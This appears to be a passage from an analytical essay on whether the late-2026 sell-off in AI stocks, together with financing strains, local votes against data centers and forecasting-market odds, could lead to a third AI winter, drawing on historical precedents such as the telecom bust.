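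The type of lender also matters. Torsten Slok (2026), an economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds are providing much more of the money than in earlier booms. Their obligations are decades away, so they are less likely than bank depositors to demand their money back overnight. His example is a data center with a useful life of 20 years, financed by a pension fund with a 20-year horizon. That match holds for the building, but about half the cost is chips that may earn revenue for only three to six years. Lenders that won't pull out of existing loans can also still refuse to make new ones, which the industry needs every year because it plans to spend trillions more.

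The ECB acknowledged that the hyperscalers' earnings had so far broadly kept pace with expectations, which gives lenders a reason to keep lending. *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin the Bank for International Settlements published in January, called the risks to financial stability moderate but said the boom could last only if AI firms met high expectations for earnings.

Smaller companies are much more exposed. Software startups survived the 2021–22 correction by cutting staff, but Cahn (2026), in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, argues that AI startups can't do the same because they have few employees and spend almost everything on chips. Without new money, they must either sell shares at a much lower valuation or go bankrupt. He adds that many venture funds spent their whole budgets in 2026. The neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that borrow heavily to build AI data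 centers, have a similar problem. The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default reached a record in early November.

The premise that lenders can stop lending is most convincing for the companies with the least money of their own. A hyperscaler with a profitable advertising or cloud business could keep funding AI from its profits for years, though it would have to build more slowly.

### The sell-off of October to December 2026

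The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on October 6. Late that month, worries about spending by the largest technology companies helped cut the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest companies on the same exchange, by $1 trillion.

In the midterm elections on November 3, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to Political Wire. Capital B, a nonprofit news organization, reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

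Technology shares fell sharply two days later. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq was down 5.2% at midday, on course for its biggest daily drop since April 2025. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (Reuters, 2026) reported that an index of chip companies fell by as much as 11.2% during the day, and that CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half their value since October 6. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the data-center capacity expected to open in the United States in 2028.

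The votes pose a different threat from weak revenue, because a company that can't get a permit can't build, however much its customers would pay. The resulting shortage of data centers might even help companies that already own them, since they could charge higher rents. Meta's president said that every hyperscaler was now considering building abroad.

On November 17 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double the figure of a year earlier, and Anthropic then went public in the largest initial share sale in history. The Nasdaq still fell 10% that week, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, and its companies lost more than $4 trillion in value. Croucher points to high valuations and rising interest rates, with the US government paying nearly 5% to borrow for ten years. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang had also quit as chief executive earlier that month amid a personal scandal.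 The board reinstated him on November 23.

US stock futures rebounded sharply that Monday, but on November 30 Cahn described the market as still "nosediving", with chip shares moving by as much as 10% in a day. He thought the fall was probably just beginning.

Nvidia's results are weaker evidence against a bubble than they look. Its revenue comes from other companies' spending on AI, so when that revenue doubles, those companies have to earn twice as much to recover what they spent. Anthropic's share sale is more informative, because investors put a record sum into an AI developer during the worst week for technology shares in six years.

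### Spending plans for 2027

Falling share prices reduce funding only if companies spend less, and the news coverage of the sell-off doesn't mention any hyperscaler cutting its plans for 2027. The closest example is Microsoft, which was tightening its oversight of some data-center projects run by Nebius and two other neoclouds, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. Dan Ives, a usually optimistic technology analyst, now predicted that spending growth would peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. But he still expected big technology companies to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027, at least a fifth more than the $828 billion the five giants planned to spend in 2026.

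Forecasts have fallen furthest for the neoclouds. In early December Bloomberg Intelligence cut its estimate of their capital expenditure for 2027 to 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion, according to 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). It lowered its forecasts by 11% for Microsoft and 2% for Amazon. The analysts blamed worse financing conditions and limits on infrastructure. They still expected capital expenditure to rise in both 2027 and 2028, but with growth slowing from about 40% to high single digits.

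## Forecasts of a third winter, and whether a crash would cause one

Erich Grunewald, who answered Eden's forecast of a winter in 2023, gave a 5% chance of a winter by 2030, defining one as a fall of at least 50% in yearly global AI investment. A commenter put the chance of such a fall at more than 30% but doubted that it would be a winter. The commenter wrote that the dot-com crash probably met the same definition, yet nobody calls 2002 to 2010 an internet winter, because internet use kept growing. Cryptocurrencies came up in the same discussion as a better match, since both investment and use had dropped.

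Grunewald accepted the point. He had chosen a loose definition on purpose to show that a winter looked unlikely even on terms that favored Eden.

### What a fall of half would look like

By one count, AI funding had already halved when Grunewald wrote. AI Impacts (2023), a research group, used the business database Crunchbase to add up funding for AI companies. Funding averaged $87 billion in 2021 but only $37 billion a year from July 2022 to March 2023, a drop of 57%. ChatGPT came out in the middle of that slump. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies, cites a much smaller fall of 28% from 2021 to 2023. That figure comes from Stanford's AI Index, which tracks private investment in AI worldwide. So whether this dip counts as a winter under Grunewald's definition depends on which database is used.

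If funding fell by half after a few years of very fast growth, it would also return only to a fairly recent level. The table halves three recent totals. The first two come from Huxiu. The third is spending by the five technology giants, which can be compared with the yearly average implied by Zitron's count for 2024 and 2025.

| Measure | Latest level | Half of it | Earlier levels |
|---|---|---|---|
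| Money raised by developers of the most advanced models | $294 billion (January to November 2026) | $147 billion | $93 billion in 2025, $30 billion in 2024 |
| Private investment in AI companies | $345 billion (2025) | $172 billion | $104 billion in 2023, $145 billion in 2021 |
| Capital expenditure of five technology giants | $828 billion (2026) | $414 billion | about $280 billion a year in 2024–25 |

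If the model developers' funding halved, they would still raise 58% more than in 2025, a year that nobody called a winter. Their funding would have to fall 94% to return to its 2023 level of $18 billion. The commenter's objection is therefore stronger now than it was in 2023. Still, a company whose funding fell back to its 2025 level would be worse off than it was in 2025, because it has since hired staff and signed leases in the expectation of raising much more.

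The choice of measure also matters because the AI Index series in Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2025) covers deals involving privately held companies, but leaves out listed companies and what firms spend on their own infrastructure. Microsoft could stop building data centers without affecting the series. And since Anthropic is now listed, the series could fall just because it no longer includes Anthropic.

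### Forecasting questions and betting markets

Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, once tried to measure an AI winter directly with an index. In *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"*, Anthony (2018) asked in June 2018 what the index's value would be at the end of 2021. The 79 forecasters settled on −0.632, and the result was −0.5. Searches did not find the index's formula, so it's unclear whether a negative number means a winter or the absence of one, or whether an error of 0.132 is large.

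Later questions are easier to interpret, but they do not directly measure a winter. Metaculus' *What will be total annual investment (in 2021 USD) in AI companies* (2022) opened in October 2022 and drew 74 forecasters. In late 2025 they expected investment of $634 billion for 2025 and $1.91 trillion for 2032, or growth of about 17% a year. These forecasts are for separate years, so investment could halve in 2027, recover by 2032 and still match them.

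Two other forecasting questions are about revenue. In June 2026, nine forecasters on Metaculus gave a 70% chance that the annualized revenue of the top two AI laboratories would exceed $1 trillion in 2030, in 2026 dollars. Axios (2026) put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $120 billion in July, which would have to grow roughly 60% a year to reach that level. *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B* (IY, 2025) is about 2027, and 141 forecasters gave it a 54% chance in October 2025. That outcome looks more likely now, since Anthropic alone made up about 60% of the Axios total, or $72 billion. A winter would be very hard to imagine if revenue reached $1 trillion, but missing that target would be weak evidence of one, because the two companies could quadruple their revenue and still miss it.

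The betting markets on an AI bubble mostly depend on share prices. Polymarket's real-money market *AI bubble burst by...?* lists six conditions and pays out if three occur within 90 days. One is a 50% fall in Nvidia's shares from their record, and another is the same fall at any of five hardware suppliers, including TSMC and Broadcom. In May, traders gave a burst by the end of 2026 a 24% chance. On October 10 they gave it 6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). That figure is badly out of date because it predates most of the sell-off. By early December Nvidia had lost 46% of its market value in seven weeks, Huxiu reported, which is close to the 50% mark.

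*AI bubble pops in 2026?*, a market on the play-money site Manifold, has an easier test. It stood at 25% in March 2026, with 59 traders. It resolves yes if seven big technology stocks fall at least 20% from their peak and stay down within a three-month period. A 15% fall in the Nasdaq 100 is also enough if major financial media explicitly blame an AI bubble. November's losses may well satisfy one of these conditions, although no hyperscaler is known to have cut its spending plans.

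A private bet will probably go the other way. In Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt put up $5,000 against $25,000 that the market would crash by the end of 2026, which implies a probability of about 17%. (This Marcus, who bet against a crash, is not Gary Marcus.) They defined a crash as at least two of the following:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
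- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-center revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Nvidia's data-center revenue would have to fall by 92% from its latest figure to meet the bet's threshold. Remmelt is therefore set to lose the bet on a crash at the end of the year, even though AI shares crashed during it. The bet's criteria track a winter more closely than the share-price tests do, because they depend on whether customers keep buying, but the thresholds are so low that revenue might not fall to them even in a severe winter.

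The highest probability quoted comes from economists at Cambridge and London Business School, but it is the probability that a bubble exists, not that one will burst. They had language models go through about 796,000 articles from 170 years of *The Economist* and score the financial ones for signs of speculation (Wilkins, 2026, *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*). They used three statistical models to turn the scores into a probability, which was 97% for AI in September 2026 and 94% for the period before the dot-com crash. The 97% is the top of a range (The Intellectualist, 2026, *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*). The economists also found that financial writers warn of bubbles far too often. Their index partly corrects for this by comparing the current volume of warnings with past volumes, but it still measures what journalists think of share prices.

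In June, Fortune (2026) reported a more specific forecast from the consultancy Capital Economics, which expected the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to end 2026 at 8,250 and then fall 21% by the end of 2027. A fall of that size would hurt AI companies that need to sell shares, but it wouldn't show whether they had lost customers or research budgets.

Another pair of markets covered whether any of several AI researchers would claim that a winter had begun. In September 2024, Manifold's *Which of the following AI pundits will publicly recant the belief* listed them at 42% for a claim before 2028 and 65% for one before 2030. A single researcher's claim would be enough to settle either market, whatever happened to funding.

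### A deliberate slowdown

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation and a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why AI might grow more slowly than its trend before 2030. Manifold's *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* covers deliberate pauses, including those imposed by regulation, and stood at 24% in September 2025, with 54 traders. The market resolves yes if people take significant action to pause AI before the end of 2030 and capabilities appear to stop improving worldwide for at least 12 months. Its creator decides the outcome and admits that the decision will be subjective. If OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all paused while a rival kept improving, the market would resolve no.

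These rules don't mention funding. But a long pause in training could lead to a winter, because it would leave some data center builders unable to repay their loans. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) made a similar point about Anthropic, one of the largest buyers of computing power. Any pause would first affect the companies that supply its chips and electricity.

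The 40% was Polymarket's price on October 10. Less than six weeks later, investors paid $81.3 billion for new shares in Anthropic, so the possibility of a pause had not deterred them. On November 30, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Such limits would threaten funding less than a full stop would, because companies could keep selling any model within them.

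### Predictions from around 2019

People also predicted a winter before the current boom. *AI Winter Sets In*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the fear around 2019 that AI would fail to deliver on inflated promises, investors would leave, and research would sputter. Venture funds had put $9.3 billion into AI startups in 2018, up more than 70% in a year, and that looked excessive. The fear proved wrong, and in the first eleven months of 2026 the developers of advanced models alone raised about 30 times the 2018 total.

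Mind Matters (2019) went further and reported that researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had "admitted that the end is near" for deep learning. Its evidence was a remark by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who compared the field to a dog that has caught the car it was chasing. That prediction was also wrong. OpenAI published GPT-3, a deep learning model, about six months later, and today's leading chatbots use deep learning too.

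*Another AI winter*, a blog post from about the same time, has a mixed record. Its author thought that researchers' use of computing power was growing unsustainably fast, which in some sense almost guaranteed slower progress over the next few years. Progress sped up instead. The author also guessed that future busts would be shorter than past ones, because industry gets feedback faster than universities do. The dip in private investment after 2021 fits this guess. Investment fell for two years, but by 2025 it was 2.4 times its 2021 level.

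That dip was the only real test of funders' patience in these years. Huxiu attributes it to rising interest rates and a general fall in technology shares. AI's failings did little to cause it, so those who predicted a winter because deep learning would disappoint were wrong about the cause.

### Why the money might come back

The dot-com crash is the usual precedent for a bust without a winter, but the telecom bust is a closer one because companies had borrowed heavily to build networks. Croucher cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond on how telecom investment soared in the late 1990s and many bankruptcies followed. Demand eventually caught up and the networks came into use, though many of the companies that built them did not survive.

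Such precedents are reassuring about the technology but much less so about funding. The Nasdaq did not regain its March 2000 peak until 2015. The assets also differ, because a fiber-optic cable laid in 1999 could still carry traffic a decade later, while an AI chip may earn money for only three to six years. If demand took that long to recover, buyers of bankrupt data centers would get useful buildings and power connections, but the chips would be obsolete.

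Paying customers are a better reason to expect a short bust. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* cites an estimate that the generative AI industry had annualized revenue of about $175 billion in June 2026, after removing double counting. The market for Lisp machines in 1987 was about half a billion dollars. Some of today's revenue comes from startups that pay for AI with investors' money, and it would disappear in a crash. But a developer with tens of billions of dollars in sales could keep a large research staff without raising more money.

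Cahn similarly distinguishes building data centers from using AI. He blames the crash on a construction boom that investors had come to call "the AI trade". While share prices fell, he was seeing AI that could design chips and circuit boards and do PhD-level battery research, all within the previous six months. He complains that some investors would fund only infrastructure, although infrastructure pays off only if people build applications on it. As an investor, Cahn would gain if others shared his optimism, but his earlier warnings about overspending suggest that he isn't simply promoting the industry.

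Investors may also move money out of a disappointing branch of AI but keep it in the field. Huxiu's analysts sorted 1,742 funding and valuation events into branches such as computer vision and self-driving cars. Funding fell by more than half in 14 of the 84 year-on-year comparisons they could make within a branch. Funding for office automation and other business AI dropped 86% after 2021, yet private investment in AI as a whole has not halved in any year since 2013. Self-driving car funding fell from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023, then reached $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. Investors were choosier this time, and Waymo alone took 68% of the self-driving money from 2024 on.

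The same analysts collected dated public promises about AI going back to 1958. They scored 124 of them and found that 13 had been kept on time. If missed deadlines were enough to drive investors away, AI would have had many more winters. The analysts count only one, in the late 1980s. Attendance at AAAI's annual meeting fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993.

This pattern probably wouldn't hold today. Business AI had raised $5.1 billion at its peak, and other branches of AI could easily absorb the investors who left it. The developers of advanced models raised $294 billion in eleven months, and no other branch could take in that much. AI's share of American venture funding has also risen from 35% in 2021 to 83% in 2026, so investors who want to spread their risk will probably have to move some money out of AI.

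Progress might continue on a smaller budget. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and outsiders have usually overestimated the figure. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer that lost half its computing power could train an equally capable model less than five months later than planned (log 2 / log 6 = 0.39 years). One that lost nine-tenths would be about 15 months late.

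### Why it might stay away

That calculation assumes algorithms would keep improving at the same pace after the cuts. Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. Deep cuts would therefore also slow progress in algorithms, and the delays would be longer than the calculation suggests. More efficient algorithms could make a winter in research less likely but a collapse in data center construction more likely. If advanced models need less computing power than investors thought, as Croucher notes, the industry may need fewer data centers, and loans that depend on full ones become riskier.

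Funding also depends on a small number of decision-makers. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend up to $720 billion in 2026, mainly on AI data centers (Veiga, 2026, *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits*). In 1973 and 1987, a handful of officials could end most of the AI funding in their countries. Now four boards of directors could come close to ending most of it worldwide. The boards have more reason to keep spending than the officials had, because each company fears falling behind the other three. But the companies face the same interest rates and have much the same shareholders, so they could also all cut spending at the same time.

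Venture investors may be slow to fill the gap. The pension funds and other institutions that supply venture firms with money have waited years for returns and spent more than they intended in 2026, and Cahn doubts that they will be eager to commit more in the new year.

Credit losses would probably prolong a bust more than falling share prices would. Shareholders can't make a company repay their losses, but unpaid lenders can force it into bankruptcy and sell its data centers cheaply, which lowers the value of other lenders' collateral. According to Croucher, the ECB warns that creditors could lose money on overbuilding even if AI transforms the economy. A gradual slowdown would be much safer. Richard Saperstein of the investment firm Treasury Partners told Reuters that lower spending would make the boom last longer, partly because it would leave the hyperscalers with more cash.

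Public opposition could outlast a financial crisis. Croucher cites research published by the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, which found that data centers raise electricity prices, more for households than for businesses. The voters who rejected data centers in November complained about this, among other things. A slower buildout might calm them. But if AI succeeds and demand for computing returns, the pressure on electricity bills will return too, and even companies that can borrow easily could struggle to find places to build.
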